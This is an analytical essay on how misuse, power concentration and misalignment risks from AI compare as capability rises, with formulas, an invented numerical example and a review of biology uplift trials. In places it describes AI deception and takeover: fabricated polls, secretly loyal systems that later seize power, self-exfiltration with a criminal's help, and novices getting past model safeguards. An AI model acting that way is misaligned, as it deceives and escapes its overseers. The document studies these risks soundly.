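# How the balance between AI misuse, power concentration and misalignment changes as AI becomes more capable

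## The three kinds of risk and the claim that their order changes

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) worry mainly about three things. Someone may use an AI system to do enormous harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. A very small group may use AI to take lasting control of a state or the world and answer to nobody. Or an AI system may itself act against the people who built it, in the worst case by taking control from humanity. These dangers are usually called misuse, power concentration and misalignment.

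Many writers also think that the balance among these risks shifts as AI improves. In the staged view, which combines their opinions, misuse is the largest danger from present and near-term systems, seizure of power by a few people is the largest while AI is replacing human labour, and misaligned AI is the largest once systems are superhuman. This order affects which safeguards governments, companies and funders should pay for, and when. But writers draw the boundaries between the three risks in different places, which changes the order.

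### Who the adversary is

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.) In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.

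The scheme's other two areas, mistakes and structural risks, involve no adversary. A mistake is harm that an AI system did not know it would cause. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering works well against them. They set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply.

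This classification has no separate category for power concentration. It appears under misuse, because a bad actor with enough automation no longer needs other people's help, and under structural risks, in a line about AI making dictatorships more stable. Other works classify it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts power concentration under "systemic risks", alongside other effects of AI spreading through society. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats human control of an obedient AGI as an unparalleled concentration of power and labels the outcome an "AGI misuse catastrophe". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* has the widest definition of misuse, covering any catastrophe that follows from human decisions about AI, including reckless ones, so a totalitarian takeover by a state or a company counts.

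If misuse includes every seizure of power, power concentration is no longer a separate middle stage and the staged view has only two steps, so the view needs narrower definitions. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, chiefly mass harm by weapons or cyberattack. Power concentration is a very small group gaining lasting, unaccountable control of a state or the world through AI. Misalignment is an AI system knowingly acting against what its developers intended.

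It is also practical to keep misuse and power concentration apart, because a policy that reduces one danger can worsen the other. Shah and colleagues want developers to prevent misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous capabilities. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, recommends in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that developers guard against coups by sharing capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone.

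### Two cases at the border

Forethought describes how a head of state could gain AI systems that obey orders to crush political opponents. In its scenario, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that follow presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order.

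In DeepMind's scheme, misuse requires that the user be the adversary and act against the developer's intent. The user here is clearly the adversary, but the developer may have built in the AI's obedience on purpose. If so, the case is neither misuse nor misalignment, since the AI does what its developer wanted. Under the narrower terms, the case is power concentration if the orders leave the leader in lasting control with nobody able to remove them, and misuse if courts and elections survive, however terrible the harm.

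The other case is an AI that is misaligned despite a benevolent aim, and harms people while pursuing its task too zealously. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI helping to plan a city. It settles on one layout for every neighbourhood, persuades the planners to adopt it, fabricates polls showing public support and hides complaints. It has information showing that most people would dislike the plan, but treats the plan as being in their interest.

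The word "knowingly" has a technical meaning here. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse, meaning a factor that lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. The system doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning it lies outside the system and its training, the harm is a mistake. For example, if an AI jokes about death without knowing that the listener is at a funeral, the harm comes from a missing fact. It is also a mistake if an AI designs a chemical compound with destructive properties it had no way to predict.

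Whether the over-zealous AI counts as misaligned therefore depends on the information it had. The definition of misalignment is broad enough to include a lending system biased against minorities and a chatbot that flatters its users, neither of which threatens civilisation. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, a much narrower problem in which a system pursues a long-term goal different from the one people wanted and deliberately disempowers them to reach it. Evidence that misalignment in the broad sense exists today is not yet evidence about deceptive alignment.

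The border between power concentration and misalignment is easier to state, because it depends on who ends up in control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state controlling superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, might dominate all other states, or the AI might escape control and dominate instead. One chain of events can lead to both outcomes in turn. Forethought points out that plotters might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and rule until those systems take power for themselves. DeepMind's scheme also allows for mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. The stronger argument that misuse and misalignment merge altogether starts from such cases.

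### What AI can do, and how far it has replaced people

"As AI advances" can refer to capability level or transition stage. Capability level is what the best AI systems can do, even if they are unreleased or not widely used. Transition stage is how far AI has replaced human work and decisions in research, the economy, government and armed forces. If a company trains a model that outdoes the best human hackers and strategists but keeps it on its own servers, the capability level jumps while the transition stage hardly changes. A few of the company's researchers may have less to do, but ministries and armies still consist of people who can refuse an order.

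Society can also change a great deal without any such jump. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) measure AI by how much lasting change it brings and argue that very large changes do not require human-level AI. They distinguish three levels of change: irreversible change in a single domain, such as nuclear weapons brought to war; broad change, such as electricity brought; and change on the scale of the industrial revolution. When they wrote, mass surveillance was already possible with enough money. They thought that whether it would permanently strengthen authoritarian governments depended more on politics than on technology.

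How much each of the two measures matters depends on the danger. Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to capabilities such as weapons design and cyberattack. All three require AI far more capable than that of April 2025. The loyal workforce and the secret loyalties also require governments and armies to be using AI. Exclusive access does not, so the company with the hidden model already has it.

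Misalignment risk also depends on both ability and use. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, gives three reasons for this risk to grow in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* Two concern ability. A model that can reason at length without showing its reasoning is more likely to end up scheming against its developers undetected, and a more able model is more likely to succeed. The third concerns use, because companies give capable models more work, more freedom and less supervision.

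This creates a difficulty for the staged view, which ties misuse and misalignment to how capable AI is but ties power concentration to how far AI has replaced people. If capability advances much faster than replacement, superhuman AI could exist in a few data centres while human officials and soldiers still run the state. The stages of power concentration and misalignment would then overlap or swap order.

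### Research speed as a scale of capability

To speak of capability levels at all, one needs a scale. A common one among AI safety researchers is the AI R&D multiplier: how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define it by a comparison. Take a leading AI company's progress in one week, and ask how many weeks the same progress would take if the company could not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up the work. If the answer is five weeks, the multiplier is 5. The comparison covers better algorithms only and rules out big increases in computing power on either side. Their estimates for four milestones were these:

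| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 |

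Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but its multiplier is much lower because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. Faster coding does little to shorten those steps. By simple arithmetic, a hundredfold gain in coding makes the whole project about five times faster if coding originally took four-fifths of the time, and slightly less than twice as fast if it took half.

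The forecast time for each step is the time people alone would need, divided by the multiplier. The median estimate is that people alone would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, assuming the first superhuman coder isn't already a superhuman researcher. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 during that step, the forecast falls to about 0.3 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these numbers rely heavily on intuition, and they published a revised model in December 2025.

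A "threefold speedup" can also include progress from spending more on computing, as well as from better algorithms. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked forecasters about a period in which AI advances as much every four months as it did in a year between 2018 and 2024. A company could in principle reach that pace by buying more chips, without any help from AI.

Redwood Research uses the multiplier to gauge how dangerous AI is at three points: when the multiplier reaches 3, when it reaches 10, and when people no longer add much to AI research. It roughly estimates that, if developers take no special precautions, the risk from misalignment is a hundred times higher at the third point than at the first. The multiplier measures misuse risk less well, because an AI's skill at improving AI is poor evidence of its skill at biology or cyberattack. Companies set separate capability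 thresholds for those skills.

"Stage" also has another meaning in this literature, unrelated to either measure. One scheme divides the life of a single AI system into training, deployment and diffusion through the economy, and pairs these with misalignment, misuse and systemic risk. Every model, weak or strong, goes through all three stages, so their order isn't a forecast of which risk will come first as AI becomes more capable. Read as a forecast, it would put misalignment first, the opposite of the staged view.

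### Three claims and where they come from

The staged view comes apart into three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The misuse claim: among the three risks, misuse is the largest from present and near-term AI.
2. The power claim: power concentration is the largest while AI is replacing human labour and decisions.
3. The misalignment claim: misalignment is the largest once AI is superhuman.

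The idea that the leading danger changes with the AI's level is older than today's chatbots. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of machine intelligence. They distinguish narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks; young AI, which is slightly above human level and starting to improve itself; and mature AI, which has taken over the world. Their table sorts disasters by these levels and by whose action causes them. At the narrow level, people start most of the disasters, which include accidents in critical infrastructure, terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens and swarms of killer drones. From young AI onward, the columns for human error, human terror and human risk-taking are empty, and the remaining entries mostly describe AIs that kill people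 to gain power or to pursue some worthless goal.

That broadly resembles the staged view, but Turchin and Denkenberger place worldwide "computer totalitarianism" at the narrow level, along with the risk that a state could gain a decisive military advantage. Power concentration is therefore not a stage between misuse and misalignment. The risk from malevolent people in command of AI also still appears at the end of the table. Turchin and Denkenberger expect overall danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point when AI reaches global power. They leave the relative probability of the scenarios to future work, so "dominate" describes only which scenarios belong to a level.

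An argument from 2022 is closer to the misuse claim. According to this argument, AI improves in steps, and each new system starts with one research group and soon reaches everyone. Systems just short of AGI will come before AGI, and somebody will use them to do harm on purpose, while harm from misalignment requires a more capable system. A 15 per cent estimate of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI would therefore apply only if humanity first survives the deliberate misuse of weaker systems, so the overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe would have to be lower.

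The logic is sound, but the argument does not give the probability needed to work out how much smaller the risk from misaligned AGI would be. Lowering it from 15 per cent to 5 would require a two-in-three chance that something stops humanity from ever facing that danger. Critics replied at the time that misuse would have to be an existential catastrophe itself to do this, so ordinary misuse would not be enough. They added that an AI able to destroy humanity on command would probably appear only shortly before one able to do so unprompted. The 2022 argument makes a good case that misuse arrives first, but a much weaker case that it is the larger risk.

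The Center on Long-Term Risk expects many of the most dangerous capabilities to arrive before AI has fully transformed society, which gives some further support to the claim about misuse. It also worries more about war than about totalitarianism, which gives little support to the claim about power concentration. Forethought makes the fullest case for that claim. It explains why replacing people with AI would make coups easier and calls preventing them a top priority, but it does not rank coups above misuse or misalignment. Redwood Research argues that the risk from misalignment rises with capability, but it too leaves open whether that risk overtakes the others.

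No single author seems to have put forward the whole sequence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closest in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorts the risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term groups. The short-term risks include bias and misinformation. The medium-term risks, then two to three years away and so due by now, are above all the misuse of AI for large-scale destruction with biological weapons. In the long term, highly autonomous systems might escape control and threaten humanity. Misuse comes before loss of control in this list, but the risks are ordered by date, and the long-term group includes further misuse. The list covers power only as a possible shift in the balance between nations and doesn't include a small group seizing control of its own country.

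## What it means for one risk to outweigh another

"Misuse is the largest AI risk today" can mean that misuse causes the most incidents, the most expected deaths, or the most expected permanent loss. Permanent loss is damage to humanity's long-term future that later generations cannot repair. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as a thousand expected deaths. A risk can rank first on one measure and last on another.

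### Incidents, deaths and permanent loss

The easiest way to compare the risks is to count incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the reports in a public database by type of risk. Malicious actors account for 35 per cent of all reported incidents, more than any other category, and for 57 per cent of those from 2025. By this measure, misuse is already the largest risk. But 329 of the 426 incidents in the category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the Repository finds very few cyberattacks among the category's incidents from the last three years. The count therefore mostly covers crimes against individuals rather than the mass harm that the misuse claim is about.

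Reporting also distorts the count of incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that such reports favour sudden harms that interest courts and journalists over slow or private ones. A scam is likely to be counted because its victim can complain, but a gradual loss of checks on a head of state may never be reported as an incident, and neither will a model's misbehaviour if nobody notices it.

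Injuries can follow a different pattern from incidents. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes 72 incidents up to October 2021 in which the problem was an unreliable system, and 29 of them involved deaths or injuries. The data are too old to describe today's AI, but they show that machines can hurt people without an attacker. Past deaths are also a weak guide to expected deaths, because much of the expected toll may come from rare events that have not happened yet.

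Severity is hard to judge even after an incident has happened. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Surveys of future risks have the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but 20th by severity, which only experts in each risk rated. The survey also used one "catastrophic" threshold for very different harms: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as lasting authoritarian rule. Saeri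 and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An earlier forecasting tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths and, unsurprisingly, produced lower probabilities.

Ranking risks by deaths can also give a different order from ranking them by permanent loss. A coup that killed almost nobody could do more lasting damage than a pandemic that killed 100 million people, if the coup made the world's government permanent and civilisation recovered from the pandemic within decades.

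### A formula for weight

A standard way to rank unlike risks is to multiply how likely each one is by how much harm it would do. The weight of a risk in a given stage is its share of the total:

weight of risk *i* = (*hᵢ* × *sᵢ*) ÷ (the sum of *h* × *s* over all the risks)

Here *h* is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a given kind of catastrophe happens if it has not happened already, and *s* is its severity, meaning how bad it would be by the chosen measure. If every severity is 1, the formula gives each risk's share of the number of catastrophes. If severity is measured in deaths, or in the fraction of the long-run future lost, the formula gives each risk's share of the total deaths or the total loss instead.

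A weight compares risks within one stage. Comparing across stages also requires the length of each stage and the chance of reaching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and survival, use a standard method for this. They add up the hazard rate over time to get cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of getting through without a catastrophe is then *e*^(−*X*). For a stage that lasts *L* years with a total hazard of *H* a year, that chance is *e*^(−*HL*). The chance of reaching a stage, *R*, is the product of these chances for all earlier stages. The chance that risk *i* causes a catastrophe during the stage is therefore:

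*R* × (1 − *e*^(−*HL*)) × (*hᵢ* ÷ *H*)

Multiplying this by the severity gives the expected loss. The calculation assumes that the first catastrophe of any kind ends the sequence.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the formula. Stage A covers present and near-term AI and lasts four years. Stage B, when AI is replacing human labour and decisions, lasts two years. Stage C, with superhuman AI, lasts five years. Severity is the fraction of the long-run future lost.

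| Risk | Severity | Yearly hazard in A | Yearly hazard in B | Yearly hazard in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Power concentration | 0.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Misalignment | 1 | 0.05% | 1% | 3% |

The formula turns these inputs into the following weights. Because of rounding, some columns add up to 101.

| Risk | A, by number | A, by loss | B, by number | B, by loss | C, by number | C, by loss |
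|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 77% | 20% | 17% | 2% | 19% | 1% |
| Power concentration | 15% | 40% | 63% | 59% | 12% | 8% |
| Misalignment | 8% | 40% | 21% | 39% | 70% | 91% |

The staged view holds in every stage if risks are compared by number of catastrophes: misuse leads in stage A, power concentration in B and misalignment in C. If they are compared by permanent loss, power concentration still leads in B and misalignment in C, but misuse no longer leads in A. Misuse accounts for 77 per cent of the catastrophes in stage A but only 20 per cent of the permanent loss, less than either of the other two risks, although the hazard rates are the same under both measures. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about whether misuse is the largest risk today, because they are using different measures.

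The result for stage A depends heavily on the severity of misuse. If a misuse catastrophe destroyed more than a tenth of the future's value, instead of a twentieth, misuse would rank first by permanent loss as well. Power concentration's lead in stage B is also fragile, because it disappears if a coup causes less than a third as much loss as an AI takeover.

The comparison changes again when it includes the length of each stage and the chance of reaching it. The chance of reaching stage B is about 97 per cent, and of reaching stage C about 89 per cent (about 92 per cent if a misuse catastrophe doesn't end the sequence). The expected loss is 0.5 per cent of the future in stage A, 4.7 per cent in B and 13.1 per cent in C. Stage A therefore accounts for less than 3 per cent of the expected permanent loss, whichever risk is largest in that stage.

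### How much of the future each catastrophe would cost

The severities in the example are as open to dispute as the hazard rates. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. An existential catastrophe is then roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90 per cent but also considers 50 per cent reasonable. The definition can cover a permanent world dictatorship as well as extinction.

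A threshold of this kind can exclude a risk completely. With a severity of 0.05, misuse falls far below both of Greaves's figures, so a count of existential catastrophes would leave it out. But 0.05 might be an average. Every misuse catastrophe might destroy a twentieth of the future, or one in twenty might end civilisation while the rest do no permanent damage. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, misuse does cause existential catastrophes.

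Which risk outweighs another also depends on ethics. If the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction is an enormous loss. Greaves points out that this is less clear on views that judge outcomes by their effects on particular people, or that care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. People with these views may still see a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, so they could rank power concentration as worse than extinction.

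*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* analyses when superintelligence should arrive, judged by the interests of people alive now, and leaves the aim of minimising existential risk for later work. If risks are weighed by the interests of people alive now, a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions counts for far more relative to a bloodless coup than it does if they are weighed by their effect on the long-run future.

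It is also uncertain whether an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that a person who would seize power is likely to be unusually selfish, and may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI's takeover would show that training had failed to make it obedient, but its other values might still be fairly good, because developers reward kindness and honesty much more consistently than evolution did.

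Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. People know far less about what a future AI would value than about what humans value, and future training may consist mostly of automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less attention to kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation.

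Swapping the two severities in the example, so that a coup counts as a total loss and an AI takeover as half, raises power concentration's share of permanent loss to 67 per cent in stage A and 85 per cent in stage B. Misalignment still leads in stage C, with 74 per cent. The third claim is therefore less sensitive to this dispute than the ranking of risks in stage A, at least with these hazard rates.

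### A smaller share of a larger total

Misuse's share of catastrophes falls from 77 per cent in stage A to 19 per cent in stage C, but the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. The share falls only because the risk from misalignment grows much faster. Given the length of each stage and the chance of reaching it, the chance of a misuse catastrophe is about 2.0 per cent in stage A, 1.5 per cent in stage B and 3.2 per cent in stage C, so nearly half of the total misuse risk falls in stage C, where misalignment is the main concern.

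Misuse can become a smaller share of total risk even as the yearly chance of a catastrophe from misuse rises. If that happened, a government that cut its defences against biological weapons because the share had fallen would be cutting them as the danger grew. It might still be right to spend most new money on misalignment, but that depends on how much risk each extra pound removes, which can't be worked out from the share or the yearly chance.

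Data on real incidents can be misread in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* shows that the proportion of incidents that come from a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion from fraud and manipulation rose every year. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the falling proportion is not evidence of that on its own, because a surge in fraud would lower the proportion of capability and robustness failures even if their number stayed the same or increased.

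### Risk per year and risk per capability level

The hazard rate is a chance per year, whereas the staged view is largely about how capable AI is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner divide the hazard rate by the speed of progress to get the risk for each unit of progress. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year at some level of capability. The total risk at that level is about 4 per cent if AI spends four years there, and about 1 per cent if it spends one.

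The difference becomes large if AI speeds up its own development. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, progress from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher takes about four years without AI help and 0.3 years with it. If the hazard is a constant 1 per cent a year, the faster pace cuts the risk during this step from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

That calculation assumes that danger builds up with time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger a state risk and distinguishes it from a step risk, which comes from the move to a new state. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, because the chance of one grows with every year of waiting. A step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, and the entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example. If the step to a superhuman researcher carries a 4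 per cent risk at any speed, the rate is about 1 per cent a year when the step takes four years and about 13 per cent a year when it takes 0.3 years. The faster transition has the same danger per level but a much higher danger per year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put both cases into one model, in which the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If nothing else changes, doubling the speed multiplies the risk per level by 2^(ζ−1):

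- With ζ = 0, the risk is a pure state risk, and doubling the speed halves the risk per level.
- With ζ = 1, the risk per level stays the same, as with a pure step risk.
- With ζ = 2, the risk per level doubles, for instance because dangerous experiments run at the same time make each other worse.

The three AI risks may have different values of ζ. Misuse looks more like a state risk, since attackers have more time to use a dangerous model the longer it is available. Misalignment looks more like a step risk, since each more capable system is a new test of whether its training worked. If this is right, and progress in stage C of the invented example doubles in speed, the stage lasts two and a half years instead of five. The misuse hazard stays at 0.8 per cent a year, while the misalignment hazard rises from 3 to 6 per cent. The combined hazard rises from 3.8 to 6.8 per cent a year, but by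 simple addition the total over the shorter stage falls from 19 to 17 per cent. Misalignment now makes up a larger share of the risk, even though no system has become harder to align.

Faster progress lowers total risk only if safety measures keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how technology changes. The hazard is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1+*t*)², where *t* is time in years. If technology grows more slowly than linearly, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster than linearly, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

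Much of the protection against AI risks takes calendar time to put in place, because legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations cannot work ten times faster when AI research does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid AI progress will force decisions on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more optimistic about the long run, arguing that a richer society will spend more on safety, so risk may rise with technology and then fall. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because stagnation is also risky while existing dangers remain. The 2024 version's results on safety spending assume that governments balance this spending well against consumption, but the paper cites Shulman and Thornley's argument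 that real policy is far from that. In *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the dangers of waiting to be low compared with those of the step to superintelligence, which was a large part of why he was wary of rapid progress in computer hardware.

### Near-term systems with long-term effects

Writers often avoid these calculations by calling misuse a near-term risk and misalignment a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another.

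The first two matter most for the staged view. Prunkl and Whittlestone consider long-term effects of existing systems, asking whether injustices that today's algorithms reinforce could have irreversible effects on inequality and how data-hungry systems may change norms about privacy. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers how AI well short of human level could shift power among states, technology companies and the public. If a ruler used such near-term systems to make a dictatorship permanent, the loss would last as long as humanity does. Conversely, a superhuman system might cause only short-term harm, such as a blackout that engineers repair within a week.

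Even definitions based only on capability can overlap. The 2022 paper uses Seth Baum's scheme, in which near-term AI already exists or is under active development with a clear path to release, and long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. A human-level system that a company was about to release would count as both near-term and long-term AI.

Confusion between how soon a risk might arrive and how much weight it deserves has led to misunderstandings. In one case Prunkl and Whittlestone describe, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument for the danger did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible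 it was to work on the problem at that time. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) adds that a perceived split between near-term and long-term concerns may become self-fulfilling.

The labels also leave out the medium term. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that a choice between "immediate" and "very long-term" had led researchers to neglect questions in between, including what particular sectors might look like in five to ten years and what AI might do before it comes close to superintelligence. Much of the argument about power concentration is about this period, since it concerns governments and armies that have handed over part of their work to AI.

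## Whether misuse is the largest risk from present and near-term AI

Those who rank misuse first usually argue that a misuse catastrophe requires far less of the AI than a takeover by misaligned AI. Hostile people already exist and bring the intent and the planning, so the AI only has to supply the skill or labour they lack. To take over, a misaligned system would have to form the aim itself, pursue it against resistance and keep whatever power it gained, which present systems cannot do.

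If these premises are true, misuse becomes dangerous at a lower capability level than AI takeover. Like the 2022 argument, this shows only which danger arrives first, not how large the danger from misuse is. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of serious attempts and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI mainly raises *p*, though it may also raise *n* by convincing people that an attempt is worth making. If misuse would otherwise cause one catastrophe every ten thousand years, doubling *p* raises that only to one every five thousand years.

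### People who want to cause mass harm

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out that individuals, criminal gangs and states all routinely carry out cyberattacks, while biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. He attributes much of the difference to physical obstacles, because an attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it, all without being caught.

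Mass killings may also be rare because very few people want to kill strangers on a huge scale. If many people would attack but can't, AI that removes the obstacle could raise the risk a great deal. If hardly anyone would attack, the number of attackers (*n*) stays small, and better help for each one adds less risk.

Forecasters seem to think skill is only part of the problem. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The danger would presumably grow less than the novices' success rate because something other than laboratory skill would still hold most attackers back.

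### Whether AI makes up for missing skill in biology

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help AI gives beyond what people could do with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of uplift in a real laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

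AI made no visible difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A better estimate, which pools all five tasks, is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 (below 1 means AI was a hindrance). The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

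The exercise was easier than an attack in some ways, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. An earlier pilot among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet, but it was far too small to be conclusive.

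The reason AI helped so little matters for the near future, because newer models can remove some causes and not others. One explanation is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, that the models often gave bad advice. This finding comes from a reanalysis of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

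In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general. Still, a computer can choose a plan because this takes no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these planning mistakes.

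Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never a safe barrier. If they are right, Hong's low completion rates are less reassuring, but their argument does not explain why most participants failed at tasks that leave out much of what an attacker would have to do.

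AI already helps novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; the ratio of the two accuracies is nearer 3.5. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that compared them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Assignment to groups was only partly random, and participants knew which group they were in, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

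Two findings suggest that these numbers could grow. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have. About nine in ten participants also had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

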